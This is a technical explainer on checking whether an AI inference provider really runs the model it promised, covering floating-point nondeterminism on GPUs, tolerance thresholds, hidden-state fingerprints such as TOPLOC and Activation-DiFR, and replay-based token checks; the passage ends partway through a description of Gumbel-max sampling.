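# Tolerance-based verification of AI model inference under floating-point nondeterminism

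## Why an honest recomputation gives different numbers

Tolerance-based verification checks whether a company is really running the AI model it claims to run. The company, called the provider, runs the model for someone else and hands over the output. A verifier later recomputes some of that work and compares the results. With an ordinary computer program, the verifier could check for an exact match, because the same program gives the same answer for the same input. But large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which round almost every number they compute, and the rounding can depend on incidental details such as how many other people were using the server. An honest provider and an honest verifier therefore end up with slightly different numbers. To allow for this, the verifier accepts any result within a set range of its own, called the tolerance, though a dishonest provider can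 try to stay within that range too.

### How a language model produces text

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In the usual design, each layer has an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step with two large matrix multiplications, and normalization steps that rescale the numbers (Gond, Kamath et al., *LLM-42*, 2026). A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token.

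After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, giving token *i* with logit ℓᵢ the probability exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random, and a fixed seed makes the draw repeatable. In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding and seeded sampling would each give the same text every time.

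The attention step needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The software stores them in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decode, it produces one token per pass, and each pass adds one key and one value to the cache.

Model inference consists almost entirely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and attention and normalization also sum long lists of numbers.

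### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. The 16-bit format bf16, a common choice for running language models, has 8 significant bits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 24. Eight bits are enough for every whole number up to 256. From 256 to 512, bf16 has only the even numbers. Now add 256, 1 and 1 in two different orders:

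- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

bf16 cannot represent 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last bit is zero, which is 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. FP32 gives 258 in either order, but the same problem starts at 16,777,216.

Floating-point addition is non-associative, which means that grouping the terms differently can change the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post, Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all of them tiny.

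GPUs reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When they multiply bf16 matrices, they usually keep the running sum in FP32 and round to bf16 only when they store the result. Adding the same terms in a different order then changes the sum very slightly, and most of the time both sums round to the same bf16 number. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the stored values differ by a full bf16 step, which is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the value. That difference then carries into the next layer's input.

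### What changes the order in practice

A GPU has many cores, and a fast program keeps them all busy. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operator, such as a matrix multiplication, and the standard libraries hold many kernels for the same operator. If there are enough separate sums, each core can compute whole sums from start to end. If there are too few, some cores would sit idle, so the library switches to a kernel that splits each sum into segments, adds the segments on different cores and combines the partial results. This kernel adds the same terms but groups them differently.

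Other users' requests can change the numerical results of a computation through batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. The batch size determines the shape of the matrices, and that shape determines which kernel runs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, held one request fixed and varied the others in its batch. The results for the fixed request generally changed with the number of other requests, although some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. The text of the other requests never affected the results.

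The software version can change the results for the same reason. Cankaya saw hidden states shift by 1 to 5% between version 11.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs, and an early version of CUDA 12, but no change between 12.8 and 12.9 on the A100.

The result also depends on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. Each GPU multiplied the same matrices, in seven shapes, in FP32 with NVIDIA's own library. No shape produced the same bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. This happens because the library uses different kernels on different GPUs. In bf16, results also differ because the tensor cores, the units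 that multiply matrices, add up their terms in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that change between GPU generations.

Large models often need several GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) identifies which ways of dividing a model leave its results unchanged. Putting different layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism) changes nothing, because each sum still happens on one GPU. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer. Some matrices can be cut so that each GPU computes complete output numbers, which is also harmless. The others have to be cut across the sum, so each GPU adds its share of the terms and the GPUs then add their partial results together. Two GPUs and four GPUs therefore group the additions differently, which can change the result. Changing only the number of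 GPUs, from 1 to 8, moved the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B by more than 4% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

The most awkward source of variation for verification is the difference between generating a text and replaying it. The provider generated the answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can run all of it through the model in one pass, which gives the matrices different shapes. This also affects attention. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that sums in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. It needs five blocks for 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones (three plus two), but only four for the same 128 tokens in a single pass. A verifier can therefore use the same GPU and software as the provider and still get different numbers.

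In Cankaya's rough ranking of these effects by size, the number format and quantization (storing weights or cached values in fewer bits) matter most, followed by the choice of attention software and then the GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the difference between prefill and decode come last. This order is encouraging because quantization is one of the main things a verifier tries to detect, but the sizes overlap in some settings.

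### Repeatable, but only under the same conditions

People often describe these differences as random. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that the order of a sum depends on how the GPU schedules its threads, which would make the order random. Thinking Machines quoted and disputed a passage from the paper.

In an atomic add, many cores add their contributions to one shared total, each as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. But the kernels that a language model normally uses to generate text contain no atomic adds. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times and got the same bits each time. The results are repeatable under the same conditions, but they depend on those conditions, above all on the batch size, which the user can neither see nor control.

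Cankaya tested whole models and reached nearly the same conclusion. When the GPU model, software, number format, parallelism and batch size were all fixed, repeated runs gave bit-identical results, even on different cards rented from different companies. Some models with integer-quantized weights were exceptions. Cankaya traced the differences to particular kernels that use atomic adds, and the same kind of quantized model became repeatable with a different kernel.

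True run-to-run variation would rule out exact agreement. If the differences instead depend on the conditions of the run, exact agreement is possible by recording those conditions and reproducing them exactly, or by using kernels whose results do not depend on batch size. Neither method is usually available to a verifier checking an ordinary server.

### From a rounding error to a different text

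Most rounding differences move the logits slightly without changing which token wins, but they can change the winner when the top two tokens have similar probabilities. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the run continued with "have" instead. Rounding error can cause a shift of several percentage points like this one. The ratio of the first two probabilities is about 1.133, or exp(0.125), so their logits differed by about 0.125, which is the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, one rounding step in one of them would account for the whole change.

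Once a single token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and no mechanism brings the two outputs back into agreement. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches of changing size, with 512 tokens per answer. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first mismatch, most requests had close to zero matching tokens before the next one.

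In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When they used kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

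Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores. They ran four models under 12 configurations (two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, three batch sizes), always with greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME, bf16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, FP32 |
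| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure, accuracy that varies by up to 9% with hardware and batch size, is in the top left cell. It comes from one model on one test of 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so it amounts to a little under three problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer and so produce many more near-ties between candidate tokens. On MATH500, the larger test, the averages barely change, but the individual texts still differ a great deal. Over 90% of the first model's answers diverged somewhere in bf16, against 2.2% in FP32. Running everything in FP32 would remove most of the problem, but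 by the paper's estimate it doubles memory use and running time.

### The provider and the verifier

A provider can save money by deviating from what it promised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells a model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion, or serves the right model with its weights quantized to 8 bits. Both substitutions reduce GPU memory use and computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds a compressed KV cache, pruned or merged weights, and a hidden system prompt, which saves nothing but lets the provider steer the answers.

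There is decent evidence of model substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from the way it answers. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Failing such a test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and the audit covered only three resellers. Deviations can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from appearing and went unnoticed for weeks. Cankaya considers a more hostile setting, in which rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement to restrain AI development.

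Output text alone is weak evidence of the subtler changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of full-precision models from that of 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed between about 49 and 52%, about the same as guessing. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) did better in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* by asking models for random numbers and studying the biases in their answers. Their audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and they attributed the differences to quantization and kernels. A customer may well object to quantization, but using a different kernel is usually legitimate.

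A verifier with its own copy of the model can check an answer much more closely by replaying it. It feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into the model together and obtains the hidden states and logits for every position in one parallel pass. The texts cannot diverge, because the verifier follows the provider's tokens even where it would have chosen others, so only a numerical difference, usually a small one, remains at each position. A replay also takes less GPU time than generating the answer. During decode, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every new token and spends most of its time waiting for them, while a replay fetches them once for a whole stretch of text. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 5 times, and Gond and colleagues at 10 to 100 times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a model whose training relied on text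 from untrusted machines, gives up to 100 times for its own checks. The gain shrinks when the provider serves many requests at once, since one fetch then serves them all. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would avoid the rounding problem altogether, but Ong and colleagues calculated that one such system would need about 23 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

The simplest check, requiring an exact match between, for instance, cryptographic hashes of the hidden states, rejects honest providers almost every time because one changed bit gives a completely different hash. Requiring identical tokens is hardly better. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match when provider and verifier share a random seed. If exactly 98% matched and mismatches were independent, an honest 300-token answer would match in full only about 0.2% of the time. Tolerating a few mismatches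 doesn't fully solve the problem, because over 95% of tokens often still match when the provider deviates slightly from the agreed configuration.

So the verifier has to decide between two hypotheses. Either the provider ran an honest configuration, meaning a combination of hardware and software that counts as running the agreed model correctly, and the differences are rounding error, or it did something else. The verifier condenses the differences into a score *S* and rejects the work if *S* exceeds a threshold τ. Two things can go wrong:

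- A false alarm is an honest computation with *S* > τ.
- A miss is a deviating computation with *S* ≤ τ.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

Missed deviations and false alarms both matter more than they might seem to, because verifiers mostly rely on spot checks. If a fraction *p* of the provider's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In Cankaya's example, one record in a thousand is false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks, so it has a 96% chance of catching a false record if every check is accurate. If the check misses nine deviations out of ten, that chance falls to 27%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest provider would face about 32 false accusations over the 3,200 checks.

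## Compact fingerprints of hidden states

A verifier can compare far more than the text if the provider also records its hidden states, but these are large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces 4,096 numbers per token after each layer, or 8,192 bytes in bf16, for a token that is usually a few letters long. Several schemes therefore have the provider send a fingerprint, a short record of the hidden states that the verifier can check against its own replay, within a tolerance.

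### From exact hashes to approximate ones

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length and is designed so that no one can find two inputs with the same string. Matching hashes therefore show that two sets of hidden states are identical, but different hashes could result from a single rounding difference or from a different model.

Rounding the numbers more coarsely before hashing would erase most small differences, but the hashes would still often fail to match. A few numbers always lie so close to a boundary between two rounded values that a tiny error pushes them across, and a single crossing changes the hash completely. If each of the 4,096 numbers had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing, the hashes would match only 1.7% of the time.

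A locality-sensitive hash, by contrast, is designed to give similar inputs similar outputs. The formal definition uses two distances, *r* < *R*, and two probabilities, *p* > *q*. Two vectors closer together than *r* must get the same hash with probability at least *p*, and two vectors further apart than *R* must get the same hash with probability at most *q*. A classic example draws a random direction and records in one bit whether a vector's dot product with it is positive or negative. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180. With 64 such bits, vectors 1 degree apart differ in about 0.4 bits on average, and vectors 30 degrees apart differ in about 11. A verifier can set a threshold between those numbers.

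*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early scheme for language models, learns its fingerprint from data. The provider passes its hidden states through a small neural network and returns the result, a vector of about 4 kilobytes per prompt. The user feeds this vector to a second small network and checks whether the output is close to a label computed from the prompt. A platform trains the networks in advance so that the output matches the label only when the hidden states come from the promised model. Across five promised models, the false alarm rate was 3.0 to 4.4% per prompt and the miss rate stayed below 3%. The user needs no copy of the model, and the check takes under a hundredth of a second. But the platform has to train a new detector for every model, and the tests only covered crude substitutions, in which a model of 7 billion parameters or fewer replaced one of 13 to 70 billion.

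### How TOPLOC works

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published three months later, needs no training. The provider makes one fingerprint for every 32 tokens it generates:

1. It collects the hidden states after the final layer for the 32 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Every earlier layer feeds into these numbers, so a change anywhere in the model can affect them.
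2. It picks the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values and notes their positions in the list.
3. It looks for an injective modulus, a number *m* such that the 128 positions all leave different remainders when divided by *m*. The positions run up to 131,071, which is too large for two bytes, but the remainders fit.
4. It reads the 16 bits of each value as a whole number and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the remainder as *x* and the value as *y*. The arithmetic is modulo a prime just below 65,536, so that every coefficient also fits in two bytes.
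5. It stores *m* and the 128 coefficients, which take 2 + 128 × 2 = 258 bytes.

The full hidden states would take 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much as the polynomial. Sending 128 positions and values directly would take at least 528 bytes. The polynomial is smaller because the provider doesn't have to send the positions. The verifier takes them from its own replay and evaluates the polynomial at each one to get the provider's values.

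A power of two such as 65,536 would be a poor choice of *m* for this model because it equals 16 × 4,096. If the same coordinate were large in two tokens 16 places apart, both positions would leave the same remainder. In the worked example that Ong and colleagues publish with their software, every fingerprint starts with the modulus 65,497.

To check a fingerprint, the verifier replays the text and finds the 128 largest numbers in its own hidden states. For each number, it divides the position by *m* and evaluates the polynomial at the remainder to get the provider's value. It then compares the exponents and mantissas of the two values. Ignoring its sign, a bf16 number equals (1 + *M*/128) × 2ᴱ, where the exponent *E* gives the rough size and the mantissa *M*, from 0 to 127, gives the detail. If the exponents differ, the verifier counts a mismatch. If they agree, it records the difference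 between the mantissas.

### A worked example with three values

Suppose the hidden states contain only 16 numbers, at positions 0 to 15, and the fingerprint keeps the largest three. To keep the arithmetic short, this toy format writes each number as two decimal digits, *E* and *M*, with the value (1 + *M*/10) × 2ᴱ. The provider's three largest numbers are:

| Position | Value | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
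| 6 | 38.4 | 52 |
| 13 | 27.2 | 47 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 46 |

The modulus 7 fails, because 6 and 13 both leave the remainder 6. The modulus 6 works: the positions 6, 13 and 8 leave 0, 1 and 2. The polynomial through (0, 52), (1, 47) and (2, 46) is

*P*(*x*) = 52 − 7*x* + 2*x*².

The coefficient −7 becomes 94 modulo 101, a prime larger than any two-digit code. The fingerprint consists of the modulus 6 and the coefficients 52, 94 and 2.

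At the same positions, the verifier's replay gives slightly different values of 41.6, 27.2 and 24.0, with the codes 53, 47 and 45. The polynomial returns 52, 47 and 46. All three exponents match and the mantissas differ by 1, 0 and 1, so the mean difference is about 0.67 and the median is 1.

Now suppose the provider also had 24.0 at position 11, just too small for its list. In the replay, rounding raises this value to 25.6 and lowers the one at position 8 to 24.0. The verifier's top three are now at positions 6, 13 and 11, so it looks up position 11, which leaves the remainder 5. The polynomial returns 52 − 35 + 50 = 67, which is meaningless because the provider never fitted the polynomial to a value at position 11. The exponent of 67 is 6, while the exponent of the verifier's 25.6 is 4, so this counts as a mismatch.

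Honest computations therefore produce some exponent mismatches, mostly around the cut-off between the 128th and 129th largest numbers. A few more come from values near a power of two, where neighboring bf16 numbers such as 15.9375 and 16 have different exponents.

Similar hidden states don't produce similar fingerprints. If the provider's first code had been 53 instead of 52, the coefficients would have changed from 52, 94 and 2 to 53, 42 and 53. TOPLOC is locality-sensitive only in that a verifier can measure how close its own hidden states are to the provider's.

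### Why the largest values survive rounding

Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding disturbs them least in relative terms. Each number in a hidden state is computed from long sums, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the size of its terms. A small result often comes from large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so its rounding error can be large relative to its value.

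Suppose every number in a hidden state carries an error of about 0.05. For a value of 20, that is 0.25% and less than half the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers, so the stored value moves by at most one step. For a value of 0.1, the same error can give anything from 0.05 to 0.15, which spans three different exponents. For a value of 0.03, even the sign could change. Randomly chosen positions would mostly hold small numbers, so checking them would mostly measure noise.

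Large values also affect the output more, since the logits are weighted sums of the values in the hidden state. Still, TOPLOC compares only one value in 1,024, and everyone knows its selection rule in advance.

### Thresholds and test results

For bf16, Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint if it has more than 38 exponent mismatches out of 128, a mean mantissa difference above 10, or a median mantissa difference above 8. One mantissa step is between 0.4 and 0.8% of the value, so a mean difference of 10 corresponds to an error of roughly 4 to 8%. Two unrelated mantissas would differ by about 43 on average. In the software's worked example, multiplying every number by 1.01 leaves all exponents matching and gives mean mantissa differences between 1 and 2, so a uniform error of 1% would pass easily.

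The number of mismatched exponents separated honest from altered runs most clearly when the prompt had been changed. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches among the 128 exponents. When the provider altered the prompt, for example by adding hidden instructions, and the verifier replayed the text with the original prompt, there were at least 67. The threshold is 38. Swapping the model also made the differences exceed the thresholds, while changing the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the attention software did not. In these experiments, TOPLOC never rejected an honest run or accepted an altered one, including in tests of whether it could distinguish number formats.

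Lower precision is the hardest case, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin for fp8, a family of 8-bit number formats, is small. A common version of fp8 keeps four significant bits, so rounding can change a single weight by about 6%. A hidden state depends on sums of thousands of such weights, and errors in both directions partly cancel. The hidden state may then change by only a few percent, which is within a mean threshold of 10 steps. The thresholds have to accept the worst honest configuration, and mild quantization causes errors only a little larger than that configuration does.

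*INTELLECT-2* and its successor projects tested TOPLOC on a much larger scale than the original experiments. Prime Intellect, the company where Ong and colleagues developed the method, trains models and generates data on computers that strangers contribute. According to *INTELLECT-2*, making the fingerprints slowed token generation by only about 1%. The software processed the hidden states 32 tokens at a time to save memory and built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept running. Contributors whose work failed a check lost their reward and their place in the pool.

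Two months later, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reported a false alarm rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties, in a run with 1,253 GPUs and four million samples. The median check took about 25 times less work than generating the text again. The false alarm rate is the number of penalties divided by the total number of samples, so the rate per check was higher if Prime Intellect checked only some of the samples. There were also fewer false alarms if some of the 37 penalized contributors really had cheated. Nobody knows how many contributors tried to cheat, so the number of undetected deviations is also unknown.

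That run used an extended version for models too large for one machine. Each machine held a few layers and passed its hidden states to the next. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) explains that the verifier first checks only the final result and, if it passes, accepts the work of the whole group. If the result fails, the verifier replays the stages one at a time and penalizes the first machine whose output is wrong. The new version also added a check on how the provider picks tokens, which fingerprints of hidden states cannot cover.

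Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object in *TensorCommitments* that a TOPLOC verifier needs the model's weights and a GPU large enough to run it, and that the method exposes internal states. The weight and GPU requirements rule out ordinary customers and anyone checking a model whose weights are secret, although spot checks reduce the work for those who can replay the inference. The privacy objection seems weaker to the extent that the verifier already holds the prompt, the answer and the weights, since it could compute the same states without the fingerprint. It would matter if the provider published its fingerprints.

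### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, computes a fingerprint from all the numbers in a hidden state instead of selecting a few. (The other, Token-DiFR, compares the tokens themselves.) The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same *k* × *D* matrix *P*, where *D* is the length of the hidden state, at least 4,096 in most current models, and *k* is a small number such as 8. The rows of *P* are random, mutually perpendicular vectors of length one.

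For a given token, the provider has the hidden state *a* and the verifier's replay gives *â*. The provider sends *f* = *Pa*, which is only *k* numbers. The verifier computes *f̂* = *Pâ* and measures the Euclidean distance between the two fingerprints:

*d* = ‖*f* − *f̂*‖ = ‖*P*(*a* − *â*)‖.

A larger distance is stronger evidence that the provider computed something else. The provider can save more space by recording a fingerprint only once every few tokens.

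This works because projection is linear, so the distance between the fingerprints depends only on the difference between the hidden states, as the second half of the equation shows. The squared length of this difference is the sum of its squared components along *D* perpendicular directions. If the directions are random, each contributes equally on average, so *k* of them contain an average of *k*/*D* of the squared length. With *D* = 4,096 and *k* = 8, this share is 1/512, and the distance shrinks by a factor of about 23, the square root of 512. Honest and dishonest differences shrink by the same factor on average, so the verifier can still tell them apart.

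The distance is only roughly preserved, because some draws of *P* capture more of a given difference than others. The squared distance typically deviates from its average by a fraction of about √(2/*k*), which is 50% for *k* = 8 and 25% for *k* = 32. This is usually precise enough to distinguish quantization from rounding if quantization makes the difference five times as long, since the squared distance is then 25 times as large. Averaging over several tokens makes the comparison more reliable. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, a random projection needs a number of dimensions proportional to log(*n*)/ε² to preserve all the distances among *n* points to within a fraction ε. This number doesn't depend on the original dimension *D*, so longer hidden states don't require longer fingerprints.

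Unlike TOPLOC, the projection has no cut-off between included and excluded numbers, so it avoids mismatches from near-ties. It also responds to changes anywhere in the hidden state. It includes the many small numbers that TOPLOC leaves out, but their errors do little harm. Euclidean distance depends on the absolute size of each difference, so an error of 0.05 counts the same whether it affects a value of 20 or 0.1.

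### What the provider knows before it commits

The averages above assume that the difference between the hidden states is independent of *P*. This holds for rounding errors, which don't depend on the seed, but may not hold if a dishonest provider knows *P* in advance. With *D* = 4,096 and *k* = 8, there are 4,088 perpendicular directions in which the hidden state can change without changing the fingerprint. The provider could try to adjust a cheaper model so that most of its errors lie in those directions, or train a small network to predict the eight numbers directly.

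Sun and colleagues demonstrated both dangers in their own scheme. When the provider could compute the expected label itself, it could search for a vector that produced that label without running any language model, and these forgeries passed 99.9% of the time. They therefore made the label depend on a secret known only to the user. A provider could still train an adapter, a small network that translates a cheaper model's hidden states into imitations of the promised model's. Fewer than half of these imitations passed when the adapter was trained on up to 400 to 800 prompts under one secret, depending on the models, so the scheme changes the secret every few hundred prompts. The scheme's check is much looser than a replay, but the experiment shows that a provider can learn to imitate a compressed hidden state if the compression stays the same for long enough.

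It is safer for the provider to commit first by publishing a cryptographic hash of its full hidden states, and for the verifier to reveal the seed only afterwards. An exact hash works here because it only has to prevent the provider from changing its own numbers later, and those numbers don't have to match the verifier's. Once the difference *a* − *â* is fixed, a random projection with *k* = 8 has only about one chance in ten million of shrinking it to less than a tenth of its typical projected length. If the provider knew *P* beforehand, it could choose hidden states that make the projected difference zero.

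*VeriLLM* (2025) uses this order for a different kind of sample. The provider commits to its hidden states with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many pieces of data into one short hash, the root. A verifiable random function, whose output nobody can predict but anyone can check, then selects the positions to compare. The provider reveals the numbers at those positions, proves that they belong to the tree, and passes if they are within a tolerance of the verifier's numbers. The drawback is that the provider must store its full hidden states, or be able to reproduce them bit for bit, until the positions are selected.

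Karvonen and colleagues describe Activation-DiFR with both parties holding the projection seed while the provider is generating. They argue that a provider would still gain nothing by running a degraded model, because it would also have to run the correct model to obtain valid fingerprints. This argument is convincing if the fingerprint has to be exact, but with a tolerance the provider only needs a good enough approximation of *k* numbers per token, and the paper doesn't test how much compute that would take. Drawing a new projection after each commitment would make this question much less important.

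### Comparing the two methods

The test bed that Karvonen and colleagues built covers three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Each model answered 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They repeated this in nine configurations:

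| Type | Configurations |
| --- | --- |
| Reference | bf16 on one H200 GPU with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models |
| Honest variations | four H200s; one A100; four A100s; one H200 with HuggingFace software in place of vLLM |
| Deviations | KV cache in fp8; weights in 4 bits; temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0; wrong random seed |

The verifier always replayed the text in the reference configuration. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores over batches of tokens. They used half of the data to set up the detectors and the other half to test them. For the main results, they left the HuggingFace runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of the honest group because these differed from the reference about as much as runs with an fp8 cache did.

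They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deviating batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They also report a stricter version that considers only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, scaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. The table shows this stricter value for Activation-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

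| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | fp8 KV cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The abstract's claim that two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 refers to the ordinary AUC. Four tokens are enough on either measure, whereas Token-DiFR needed about a thousand tokens for the 4-bit weights and up to ten thousand for the cache.

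The AUC measured with the false alarm rate held below 1% is more trustworthy here than the ordinary AUC. A wrong random seed changes which tokens the provider picks but not how it computes the hidden states, so a fingerprint should not detect it. Yet the ordinary AUC for the wrong seed was about 0.87 with 16 tokens. The honest group mixed several types of hardware while each deviating run used only one, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a detector can pick up such differences by mistake. Under the stricter measure, the value dropped to 0.51.

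The table compares how many bytes per token Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC need to judge blocks of 32 tokens at a given AUC. Each figure comes from the combination of numbers per fingerprint and fingerprinted tokens per block that reached that AUC with the fewest bytes. The test was to detect an fp8 KV cache, and the AUC is again the strict version. Each cell lists Activation-DiFR first, then TOPLOC.

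| AUC at least | Llama-3.1-8B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needs about half as many bytes as TOPLOC when the provider and verifier both use an H200, and as little as a seventh as many when the provider uses an A100. These figures assume one byte per number in a fingerprint. TOPLOC stores two, so the real amounts may be higher, but the ratio between the methods would change little if both used the same format. Activation-DiFR's developers ran the comparison themselves, though they chose TOPLOC's settings with the same freedom as their own method's.

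Whether the GPUs matched made a bigger difference than the choice of method. To reach an AUC of 0.999 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.281 bytes per token with matching GPUs and 7.25 with different ones, about 26 times as many. The original TOPLOC fingerprint takes about 8 bytes per token. With different GPUs, that would give an AUC of only about 0.95, assuming its layout performs about as well as the ones in this test.

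The results also help settle a disagreement about TOPLOC. *INTELLECT-2* states that it reliably detects quantized models, while Karvonen and colleagues write that its single set of thresholds, tuned to work for every model, fails to detect changes as small as quantization. But in their tests, they could use TOPLOC's scores to detect 4-bit weights within a handful of tokens once they fitted the threshold to the model and averaged over several tokens. The 128 values evidently contain enough information to detect quantization, and much of the weakness comes from using the same thresholds for every model.

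## Checking tokens and logits against a replay

The provider has to record a fingerprint of the hidden states while the model runs, and the fingerprint doesn't show how the provider picked its tokens. The verifier can also use the output text as evidence, with no extra work for the provider, if it can work out which token the promised model should have produced at each position. With greedy decoding, that is the token with the highest logit in the replay. With random sampling, many tokens are legitimate, so the verifier also needs the random numbers that the provider used.

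### Gumbel-max sampling and shared seeds

Most current inference software, including vLLM, draws random tokens with the Gumbel-max method:

1. The software discards unlikely tokens. Top-*k* filtering keeps the *k* most probable ones, and top-*p* filtering keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
2. For each remaining token *i*, it draws a random number *uᵢ* between 0 and 1 and computes the noise *gᵢ* = −ln(−ln *uᵢ*).
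3. It multiplies the noise by the temperature *T*, adds it to the logit to get the total *zᵢ* = ℓᵢ + *Tgᵢ*, and picks the token with the highest total.

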